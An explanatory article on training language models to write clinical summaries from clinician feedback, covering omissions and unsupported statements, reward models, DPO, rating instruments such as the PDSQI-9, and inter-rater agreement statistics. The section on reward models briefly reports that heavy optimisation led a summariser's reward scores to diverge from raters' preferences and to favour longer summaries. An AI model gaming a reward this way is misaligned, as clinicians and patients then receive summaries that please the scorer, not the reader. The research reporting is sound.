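# Expert clinician feedback for training language models to summarise medical records and consultations

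## Clinical summaries and how human feedback trains a model

A clinical summary condenses a patient's records, or a recorded consultation, so that a clinician can act without reading all the source material. Doctors and nurses have long written these summaries by hand, but language models, which generate text by predicting one word after another, now draft many of them for clinicians to check. A clinician who corrects a draft, or picks the better of two, also gives developers an expert judgement of what a good summary looks like. Developers borrowed the methods for training on such judgements from research on summaries of internet posts, where a mistake does very little harm. In medicine, the harm depends on who reads the summary and what they do next.

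### The main kinds of clinical summary

The *discharge summary* covers a hospital stay. The ward team writes it when the patient leaves, mainly for the general practitioner (GP) or other primary care doctor who takes over. That doctor needs to know which problems remain open, which test results need follow-up and which medicines the patient should now take. *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* names these as key elements and warns that gaps in them can affect the patient's health. *What makes a “successful” or “unsuccessful” discharge letter?* cites incident reports from primary care and data from medical defence organisations, both of which identify poor discharge communication as an important cause of adverse events. Even an accurate summary can be unclear. *GPs’ perceptions of unintelligible text or codes in discharge summaries*, a national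 survey of Danish GPs, found that most respondents had received summaries with passages they could not understand, and that most considered this a threat to patient safety.

The *brief hospital course* is the section of the discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization* that clinicians short of time may read only this section. A fact left out of it may therefore never reach the next doctor.

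A *consultation note* records a clinic visit, and a model can write one from a transcript of the conversation. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) had their model write two parts of the note: the "Subjective" part (the patient's own account) and the "Assessment and Plan" (the doctor's reasoning and next steps). The doctor who held the visit reads the draft first and can check it against a fresh memory. A colleague who reads it months later has only the note to rely on, and a wrong dose in the plan can be copied from one prescription to the next.

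With an *overview of a long record*, even the first reader may lack that memory. A hospital patient's file can contain hundreds to thousands of notes, according to *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. GPs face the same problem on a smaller scale when they prepare for a consultation or refer a patient to a specialist, the two uses that *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes. The overview is often the clinician's first view of an unfamiliar patient, and *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* points out that such a reader may therefore struggle to tell a rare but true detail from a model error.

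The *radiology impression* is the conclusion of an imaging report. It tells the doctor who ordered the scan, and increasingly the patient, what the findings mean. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* calls it the most critical component of the report. In *Clinicians' Behavior Toward Radiology Reports*, a small survey at one hospital, 43.9% of physicians read only the conclusion or skimmed the report. Mistakes in the impression also spread, because referring doctors in a French national survey, *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, largely copied the conclusion into their own records or paraphrased it there.

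### Omissions and unsupported statements

A short invented case shows the two mistakes that matter most in all of these texts. Suppose a hospital record contains this:

> A 74-year-old woman had pneumonia and was given antibiotics. On day 2 her kidney function was worse, so her ramipril (a blood-pressure tablet) was stopped. She went home on day 5. Her GP is to repeat the kidney blood test in one week, then decide about ramipril.

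A model drafts this summary:

> This 74-year-old woman came in with pneumonia and received antibiotics. The team stopped ramipril because of a dry cough. She went home on day 5.

The record is the *source*, the material that the summary is based on and that a reader can check it against. The blood test is an *omission*, a clinically relevant fact that is in the source but missing from the summary. The cough is an *unsupported statement*, something in the summary that the source does not support, which many papers call a hallucination. It is plausible because ramipril is well known for causing a dry cough, and the wording gives no sign that it is unsupported. A GP who trusts this summary has no reason to order the test, and may well switch the patient to a related drug that carries a similar risk for her kidneys.

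A *rater*, meaning a person who scores, compares or corrects summaries, can find the cough fairly mechanically by checking each claim in the summary against the source. No sentence in the summary points to the missing blood test, so the rater has to read the source and decide what belonged in the summary. That decision takes clinical knowledge because every summary leaves out most of its source on purpose.

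Both mistakes occur in real use. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of written comments from ten physicians on summaries inside a working record system. Most of the feedback was positive, but one summary described "moderate" aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as "severe", and the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also found both mistakes in summaries of 100 visits, though individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A few errors could still be dangerous despite that low average, and training should ideally discourage those much more strongly than trivial ones.

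### Training by imitation

The usual first step in training does nothing of the kind. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers take an existing model and train it further to imitate example summaries. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a source $x$ and an example summary $y$, training lowers this number, the loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

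Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and each term uses the probability the model assigns to the next token of the example, given the source and the tokens so far. All logarithms are natural. Examples are easy to find because hospital archives contain many of them. Aali and colleagues extracted 270,033 clinical notes, each paired with a brief hospital course, from the records of one Boston hospital.

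The loss does not account for how important an error is. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, made this objection in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where they pointed out that imitation does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. Suppose an example summary contains "started ramipril 5 mg". The model gives "started" a probability of one quarter because it favours "commenced", and gives "5" the same probability because it favours "50". Each token adds $-\log 0.25$, about 1.39, to the loss, even though "commenced" means the same as "started" and 50 mg would be a tenfold overdose.

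A model trained by imitation also copies the faults of its examples. Wang and colleagues found the notes in the largest public collection of clinic dialogues, 207 cases, so uneven in format, style and quality that they had another model write new ones, in a format that a panel of physicians considered best practice. In a blinded comparison by Aali and colleagues, five clinicians rated summaries of 30 cases. They preferred the summaries by GPT-4, which was given one example in its prompt, both to those by a smaller model after supervised fine-tuning and to the originals by hospital clinicians. GPT-4 had already been trained on human feedback, but it differed from the smaller model in many other ways, so the result is weak evidence about which training method is best. It does suggest that a model can improve on clinicians' own summaries, and supervised fine-tuning does nothing to push a model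 past the summaries it copies.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

Asking people to judge summaries instead of writing them avoids part of this problem. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is also often easier. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 judgements on summaries of Reddit posts. They recruited paid crowd workers without clinical training through a freelancing platform and two labelling services. In an earlier, similar project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. This time the team trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

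Each judgement yields a *preference pair*: two summaries of the same source, one marked as better. To get from these verdicts to a score for summaries that nobody has compared, the team trained a *reward model*. They took the model from supervised fine-tuning and added a final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a source and a summary. The link between such scores and people's choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers summary $y_1$ to $y_2$:

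$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It does this by lowering the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the summary that won and $y_l$ is the one that lost.

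Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then puts the scores to use. The summarising model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the summarising model's weights so as to raise this quantity:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term penalises the model for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could produce texts unlike any the reward model was trained on, for which a high score means little. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty's strength. As the drift grew, raters at first liked the summaries better, then worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

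The method worked well when the model was optimised moderately against the reward model. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times that size with supervised fine-tuning only. Part of the gain came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries; correcting for this lowered the preference by about 5%. The reward model also tended to score longer summaries higher. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. It is also unclear whether the same hours of human work would have achieved as much through imitation, because the team could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality written examples.

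### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing and is often unstable. The OpenAI team needed about 320 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor) to train its 6.7-billion-parameter model this way. Rafailov and colleagues developed *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Their starting point is that the best possible trade-off between reward and drift has a known form. For any reward $r$, the ideal model is

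$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible summary of the source, which is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the equation round and solve it for the reward:

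$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same source. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical for both summaries, so it cancels. What remains of each reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the ideal one, call this logarithm $h(y)$:

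$$h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

- $x$ is the source, $y_w$ the preferred summary and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training would write summary $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same for the frozen copy.
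- $h(y)$, the log-ratio, is positive if training has made a summary more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
- $\beta$ scales the difference between the two log-ratios. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller drift from the reference model is enough to satisfy the loss.
- $\sigma$ converts the result, the margin, into the probability of the choice that the rater made, and $-\log$ converts that probability into a penalty.

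In an example with one pair of notes, $\beta$ is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. The two models start out identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Later in training, the preferred note's log-ratio has risen to +2, making the note about seven times as likely as at the start. The rejected note's log-ratio has fallen to −3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The margin is now $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62 and the loss has dropped to about 0.47. The pair also has less effect on the weights, because its gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38. This factor is largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin and loss, even though the preferred note would then be less likely than at the start.

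*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler implementation and more stable training. On Reddit summaries, human raters preferred DPO's output to that of reinforcement learning 58% of the time. The medical evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to condense discharge notes into two or three sentences. Its average grade out of 5 rose from 4.11 to 4.21 with supervised fine-tuning and to 4.34 with DPO. But GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and gave the grades, while an older Llama model wrote the rejected summaries. The model may simply have learned to write what GPT-4 rates highly. *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes a project that used DPO to stop a model from inventing earlier scans, but GPT-4 curated those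 pairs too. Wang and colleagues are among the few who have applied DPO to physicians' own choices.

A preference pair records which note the rater chose but not why. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* that each comparison conveys little information for the human effort it takes, so they trained on written comments instead. *Edit feedback*, the changes that a clinician makes to a draft, would at least mark the words at fault. Suppose a clinician compares two drafts about the woman with pneumonia. Note A mentions the blood test in a long, clumsy sentence. Note B reads smoothly but leaves out the test and gives a cough as the cause. The clinician picks A because it mentions the blood test, but training then pushes the model towards the whole of A, including the clumsy sentence. The training signal would be the same if a rater had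 picked A only because it was longer.

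## Setting the standard and collecting clinicians' ratings

A preference pair does not record the rater's reasons, so developers need to decide what makes one note better than another before rating starts. They cannot simply use clinicians' existing notes as the standard. *Quality of outpatient clinical notes* found no agreed definition of a good note in the medical literature, and doctors who check one another's notes disagree a good deal.

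Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, had five GPs check notes on 57 mock consultations. Each consultation had four notes written by language models and one by the doctor who held it. The GPs found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in the doctors' notes, compared with 3.9 and 6.6 in the models' notes. Some of the doctors' mistakes were real. For example, one wrote that a patient's wife and children had been vomiting, when the patient had mentioned only one child. In another note, the GPs marked conditions that the doctor had inferred and the patient had never stated, but a senior clinician who reviewed their corrections found nothing wrong with the note. Many of the omissions reflected the GPs' habits, since some write down nearly everything and others only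 the most important facts.

The scores in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) show how much such habits can make ratings differ. Three doctors checked the same nine notes. Doctor A counted 5 minor omissions and 8 major ones, doctor B counted 38 and 23, and doctor C counted 5 and 23. Training on doctor B's judgements would push a model much more strongly towards long notes than training on doctor A's.

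Agreeing on a format removes some of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues had physicians agree on one before any rating began. For a pilot that Stanford University (2026) describes, hospital doctors took their format from a best-practices template: one line on why the patient came in, an overview of the stay, then a structured summary for each diagnosis. But a format mostly determines where facts go, so people can still disagree about which facts to include.

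*Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) dealt with that by listing the facts first. A clinician listens to the recording, writes down every fact, and marks each as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. A fact is critical if its absence could lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment later, as with the repeat blood test for the woman with pneumonia. Raters then tick the facts a note contains and check each of its statements against the list.

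Savkov and colleagues had three clinicians rate 20 notes this way and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The clinicians reached 0.74 on whether each fact was present, but a modest 0.52 on how important each statement was. Agreement on the number of omissions each rater found was 0.97, compared with 0.37 for Moramarco and colleagues, whose raters had no checklist. The two studies used different consultations and different numbers of raters, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the checklist improved agreement.

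A checklist takes a long time to write, and its contents depend on who writes it. Checklists for ten-minute consultations had 56 items on average and took about an hour each. When two clinicians wrote checklists for the same ten consultations, the second clinician's lists contained 94% of the first's facts, but the first's contained only 78% of the second's. A team could manage this work for a small set of test cases, but it would probably be too expensive for thousands of training examples or for a hospital file with hundreds of notes.

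### The PDSQI-9

A fixed list of qualities takes much less work, because the same list serves for every summary. Stetson, Morrison and colleagues began the best-known list for clinical notes in *Preliminary Development of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument* (2008). They collected adjectives that clinicians use for good documentation and had physicians and nurse practitioners score the importance of each. A nine-item version, the PDQI-9, followed in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (2012), where 31 physicians tried it on admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. Raters give a note 1 to 5 points each for being up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent.

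Researchers soon applied the PDQI-9 to notes written by language models, usually after changing it. *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality* left out "up-to-date" and "synthesized" because raters who had only a recording could not answer them. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians used a version that dropped "up-to-date" and added an item for hallucinations. That version's total still runs from 9 to 45, like the original's, so two papers can report a score of 38 out of 45 for different sets of qualities. *Beyond Time Saved* cites an emergency medicine study in which the PDQI-9 itself did not adequately separate better notes from worse ones.

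*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced the PDSQI-9, which adapts the list to summaries that a language model writes from several notes. The new list keeps seven of the old items and replaces "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" with "cited" and "stigmatizing". The right-hand column below applies each item to the woman with pneumonia.

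| Item | What the rater judges | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cited | Whether statements point to the notes that support them | "Stopped ramipril" should link to the entry for day 2 |
| Accurate | Whether the summary is free of incorrect information | "Because of a dry cough" is false |
| Thorough | Whether anything important is missing | The repeat kidney test is missing |
| Useful | Whether the content suits the reader | The GP needs the open decision on ramipril more than daily temperatures |
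| Organized | Whether order and grouping make sense | The kidney result, the stopped tablet and the planned test belong together |
| Comprehensible | Whether the wording is clear to the reader | A ward's private abbreviation would confuse a GP |
| Succinct | Whether the text is brief and free of repetition | One mention of the antibiotics is enough |
| Synthesized | Whether the summary connects facts into a clinical picture | Her kidney function got worse, so the team stopped ramipril |
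| Stigmatizing | Whether the language demeans the patient | "Non-compliant", for someone who missed a tablet |

Under "thorough", the instrument separates *pertinent* omissions from *potentially pertinent* ones and penalises the pertinent ones more heavily. Leaving out the latest result of a DEXA scan, which measures bone density, is a pertinent omission in a summary for a doctor treating the patient's osteoporosis, because the next treatment decision depends on that result. In a summary for a surgeon about to repair the same patient's hernia, the omission is potentially pertinent at most. Raters therefore need to know who the summary is for. Otherwise each will imagine a different reader, and some of the resulting disagreement will look like a difference of medical opinion.

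The wording of the items came from a semi-Delphi process, in which experts comment on drafts over several rounds. For the validation, GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, summarised real records from several specialties. Seven physicians completed standardised training and then answered 8,329 questions on 779 summaries. The 779 probably counts ratings rather than distinct summaries, because the reported correlation between note length and the succinctness score is −0.200 with a p-value of .029, which implies about 120 cases. With 779 cases, the p-value would be far below .001. About 120 summaries, most of them rated by all seven physicians, would fit both figures.

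The headline reliability is an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) of 0.867. An ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between summaries, with 1 as the maximum. This one describes the average of several physicians' scores, and averaging cancels out individual quirks. It also forgives a physician who is stricter than the rest throughout, as long as the pattern of scores is similar. If one rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has

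$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Averaging several clinicians' ratings makes them much more reliable. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) had senior diabetes clinicians score written answers about glucose readings. The ICC was 0.272 for a single rater and 0.529 for the average of three, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. For the PDSQI-9, the same formula converts the ICC of 0.867 for seven raters to about 0.48 for one physician, which is the more relevant figure for a developer who can collect only one rating per summary.

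The validation also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.879, which measures whether the items rise and fall together, not whether physicians agree. A high value means the items measure something in common, so the nine scores contain much less than nine separate pieces of information. A factor analysis grouped them under organization, clarity, accuracy and utility, and these four factors explained 58% of the variance. These results don't show whether higher scores lead to safer care. Still, the PDSQI-9 is probably the best starting point for rating summaries of long records, and *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* has language models fill it in as well.

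### Scores, choices, edits and comments

Clinicians commonly give their opinions in four ways: scoring each quality of a note, choosing between two notes, editing a draft and commenting freely.

| Form of feedback | Information gained | Clinician time | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores per quality | Which quality is weak, though not where in the text | Grows with the number of items | Raters use the scale differently |
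| Choice between notes | Which note is better overall | Quick to record, but there are two notes to check | The reason stays hidden, and length or style may have decided |
| Edits | The words at fault and a corrected version | Minutes per note, plus time to study the source | Personal style gets mixed up with corrections |
| Free comments | The reason, including problems nobody foresaw | Short, if the clinician bothers at all | Patchy coverage, and someone has to sort the text |

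Adding criteria to a rating scale does not always yield more information. Moramarco and colleagues mention an earlier study in which three experts scored notes on 30 criteria and found the scale too difficult to use. Choosing the better of two notes is simpler, and Savkov and colleagues point out that some studies have found rankings more consistent than scores. But each choice yields only one bit of information, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing every pair among five notes on one consultation takes ten judgements.

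The GPs in the study by Moramarco and colleagues took an average of 136 seconds to read and correct a model's note, and 97 seconds for a doctor's. These times exclude listening to the consultations, taking notes and classifying the errors. With those tasks included, each GP spent about 30 hours on 285 notes, or more than six minutes per note.

Software can record editing time in the background, which makes it a free measure of quality, but it can understate serious errors. It correlated more strongly with omissions (0.77) than with incorrect statements (0.54), probably because typing in a missing fact takes longer than deleting a false statement. Deleting "because of a dry cough" takes a second or two, so a developer who used editing time as the training signal would treat that phrase as a trivial fault, even though it could lead the GP to the wrong drug.

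Comments can explain what a score or an edit leaves unclear, and a pilot at Stanford shows how many a hospital can expect. In *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, Liang, Colston and colleagues report on a tool that summarised inpatient records between July and September 2025. The 26 participants were mostly physicians and advanced practice providers, with three nurses and two case managers. They generated 783 summaries. The team asked for feedback on every one, but only 172 received a structured rating and 124 (16%) a comment.

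The language model Gemma 3 27B then split the comments into 331 segments and labelled each with a topic and a sentiment, using prompts physicians had helped refine. Some of the results were specific enough to act on. For example, 21 of the 26 segments on laboratory results were negative, as were all six on timestamps. However, the model sometimes produced two labels for the same topic.

Clinicians labelled 62% of the summaries they rated (107 of 172) "helpful without errors", but nobody knows what they thought of the 611 they didn't rate. They may have skipped the form because the summary was fine, or because it was useless and they were too busy to say so. *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice* also combined inaccurate and omitted information in its most common error category. That may be good enough for monitoring a tool, but it makes the ratings less useful for training, because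 fixing an inaccuracy means removing text and fixing an omission means adding it.

Given these trade-offs, a sensible approach for training is to have clinicians choose between two notes and give a short reason, and to collect full scores or edits on a smaller sample. For the reason, they could tick "omission", "unsupported statement" or "style" and mark the passage. This adds some seconds to a task in which most of the time is spent reading the source.

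### Running the rating sessions

Raters need the source next to the summary, or they will miss omissions. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* gave its raters the recording and transcript of each visit. They scored two notes, one by a language model and one by a physician, which were labelled "Model 1" and "Model 2" so that raters would not favour either kind of author. The order of the notes should also be random, because a rater who has just read a thorough note will spot the gaps in the next one more easily. Moramarco and colleagues shuffled the notes for every consultation and did not tell the GPs that a person had written one of them.

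Neutral labels do little to hide who wrote a note if the notes look different. Doctors' notes in that study averaged 17 sentences and the models' notes 21.5, and a GP's shorthand, such as "3/7" for three days, is easy to recognise. Developers can at least give all notes the same headings, font and bullet style before anyone rates them. This also keeps a model from learning to favour bullet points when clinicians actually liked the content. Cutting notes to equal length would go too far, because it could remove facts that the rater is supposed to look for.

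All raters need practice before their judgements count. Savkov and colleagues gave three clinicians written instructions and two practice tasks, then had them discuss every disagreement and reach a joint decision. These discussions also expose badly defined items. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated summaries of data from wearable devices. Their ICC was 0.478 for how well a summary used context and −0.088 for whether its reasoning was "justifiable", which amounts to no agreement. The paper attributes this to the physicians' individual thresholds, but a vague definition would produce the same result, and only talking to the raters could show which was the cause.

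Several raters should see some of the same cases so that their agreement can be measured, but they need not share every case. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal health assistant, about 31% of the answers received ratings from all three experts, 42% from two and 27% from only one. This averaged about two ratings per answer, a third fewer than if every expert had rated every answer. On the shared answers, the experts agreed moderately about correctness (0.45 on a form of kappa, a statistic explained below) and very little about the quality of communication (0.14).

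Raters' reasons for their ratings matter most where they disagree. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One of them, a gastroenterologist, answered "comparable" 22 times, mostly in scenarios outside that specialty. With only a tally of the answers, this would have looked like a difference of opinion. It is also a mistake to treat real differences of opinion as noise. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found poor agreement among three experts who rated mental health chatbots, and attributed it to each expert consistently applying a different clinical framework. Averaging their scores would train the model towards a standard that none of them used.

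### Measuring agreement

Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 notes and either accept or reject them:

| | Doctor B accepts | Doctor B rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Doctor A accepts** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **Doctor A rejects** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 notes, so raw agreement is 85%. Some of that would happen even if neither doctor read anything, because both accept most notes. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

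$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from each doctor's own acceptance rate. Two doctors who accepted 88% and 87% of notes at random would both accept a note with probability $0.88 \times 0.87$ and both reject it with probability $0.12 \times 0.13$, so $p_e$ is the sum, 0.781. Kappa is then $(0.85 - 0.781)/(1 - 0.781)$, or about 0.31.

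*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. It sets $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average rate of acceptance, so $p_e$ cannot exceed one half. Here $\pi = 0.875$, which gives $p_e = 0.219$ and an AC1 of $(0.85 - 0.219)/(1 - 0.219)$, or about 0.81. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* explains that Gwet objects to kappa because its chance term can reach 1, when chance agreement should not exceed one half.

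The same 100 notes therefore yield 85% raw agreement, a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.81. On the usual scale for kappa, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reproduces, 0.31 counts as "fair" agreement and 0.81 as "almost perfect". Researchers also use this scale for AC1, as *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* does. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls that inappropriate and warns that the two statistics cannot be compared. Readers can therefore learn very little from a reported "agreement of 0.81" if the paper doesn't name the statistic.

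The gap between raw agreement and kappa also appears in real ratings. The three physicians in *Think Like a Doctor* agreed in most cases, but nearly all their preferences favoured the same simulator, and a version of kappa for several raters was −0.06. The choice of statistic can also reverse a ranking. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked answers by several language models as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers by a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and 82.9% of those by the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.618 against 0.656. Few of the small model's answers were correct, so physicians who marked nearly every answer incorrect would have agreed most of the time by chance.

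*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, which would include most ratings of fairly good summaries. This advice needs some care for training data, because a model that already writes acceptable notes most of the time has the most to learn from the rejected ones, and the low kappa reflects disagreement about those notes. It is safest to report raw agreement, a named statistic and the full table of counts. In the invented example, the table shows that doctor B accepted 7 of the 12 notes that doctor A rejected. A model trained on doctor A's rejections alone would mostly learn to avoid notes that doctor B considers fine.

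## Clinicians or crowd workers as raters

Clinicians' time is expensive, and two clinicians who read the same notes can reach opposite judgements. But Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on crowd workers' judgements and got good summaries of Reddit posts. Developers therefore have reason to ask which parts of rating a clinical summary need a clinician. The table sorts the main judgements, again using the example of the woman with pneumonia.

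| Judgement | Example | Suitable rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar, layout, repetition | The summary mentions the antibiotics twice | Anyone who reads carefully |
| Whether a stated fact appears in the source | "She went home on day 5" | A trained crowd worker with the source at hand |
| Whether a missing fact matters | The repeat kidney test | A clinician, ideally one who would use the summary |
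| Whether the plan follows from the findings | Restarting ramipril before the test result is back | A clinician, sometimes a specialist |
| Whether a patient can understand the text | "Renal function" instead of "how well your kidneys work" | Patients |

Crowd workers are suited to checking a summary's facts against the source only when both texts use similar words. If the record has "AKI, ACEi held" and the summary has "the team stopped ramipril because her kidney function got worse", the rater needs to know that AKI is acute kidney injury and that ramipril is an ACE inhibitor.

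The cleanest test would be to train the same medical summariser twice, once on clinicians' labels and once on crowd workers' labels, and have clinicians compare the results. A brief search found no such study, so the evidence below is indirect. Most of it comes from other medical tasks, and several of the studies did not train a model.

### Crowd labels as training data

The closest experiment to that test was on relation extraction, which means deciding whether a sentence states a particular link between two medical terms, such as a drug treating a disease. In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) trained the same classifier on expert labels and on crowd labels for the same 975 sentences from medical abstracts. Their experts were third-year medical students who had just taken the US licensing exam. One student labelled each sentence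 for about $2.00, and fifteen crowd workers labelled it for a total of $0.66. The paper reports that the crowd cost two thirds as much as the experts, but at these prices it cost one third as much.

The method, CrowdTruth, treats disagreement between workers as information about how clear a sentence is. Workers chose from twelve relations, plus "other" and "none", and could choose several. If $v_r$ is the number of workers who chose relation $r$, the score of that relation is

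$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{v_r}{\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. In one of the paper's examples, "diagnoses" got seven votes, "treats" and "associated with" got three each, and "prevents" and "other" got one each. The denominator is $\sqrt{69}$, or about 8.3, so "diagnoses" scores 0.84 and "treats" 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the sentence becomes a positive example of "diagnoses" with a weight of 0.84 and a negative example of "treats" with a weight of 0.64. If nobody had chosen "treats", the negative example would have had the full weight of 1.

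The team measured the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's marked items that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct items that it marks). The crowd-trained classifier scored 0.642 for "cause" and 0.854 for "treat", against 0.638 and 0.832 for the one trained on the students' labels. These scores may slightly overstate the crowd's performance, because the team reported the crowd's results at the best threshold and settled disputed test sentences itself. Pooling several workers' labels was essential. With labels from one randomly chosen worker per sentence, the scores fell to 0.483 and 0.811, and it took about ten workers to get a stable result.

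The two groups also made different mistakes. Crowd workers sometimes saw that a sentence was about treatment but missed that it linked terms other than the two in question. The students tended to see links they already knew to be true. For example, they judged that a sentence stated the cause of haemophilic arthropathy (joint damage from haemophilia) when it only mentioned who had first described the relation. For the same reason, a doctor could easily accept the dry cough in the summary about the woman with pneumonia, because ramipril can cause one. A careful lay reader who didn't know this would check the record and find no cough.

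Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, found a clear advantage for experts. They also trained an extraction model, not a summariser, to highlight every passage in a clinical trial abstract that describes the treatments under study. The model reached an F1 of 67.0 out of 100 with expert labels on 1,000 randomly chosen abstracts, but only 65.3 with crowd labels on all of the roughly 5,000 abstracts. The crowd-trained model was more precise (82% against 71%), but it found only 54% of what it should have highlighted, compared with 63% for the expert-trained model.

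Yang and colleagues point out that their experts had advanced medical degrees and that their task was probably harder. The form of the task may matter just as much. CrowdTruth workers received two terms and a list of possible answers, whereas Yang's workers had to search a whole abstract for passages. Checking a claim in a summary is more like judging two given terms, while finding an omission is more like searching an abstract, where the crowd missed a lot.

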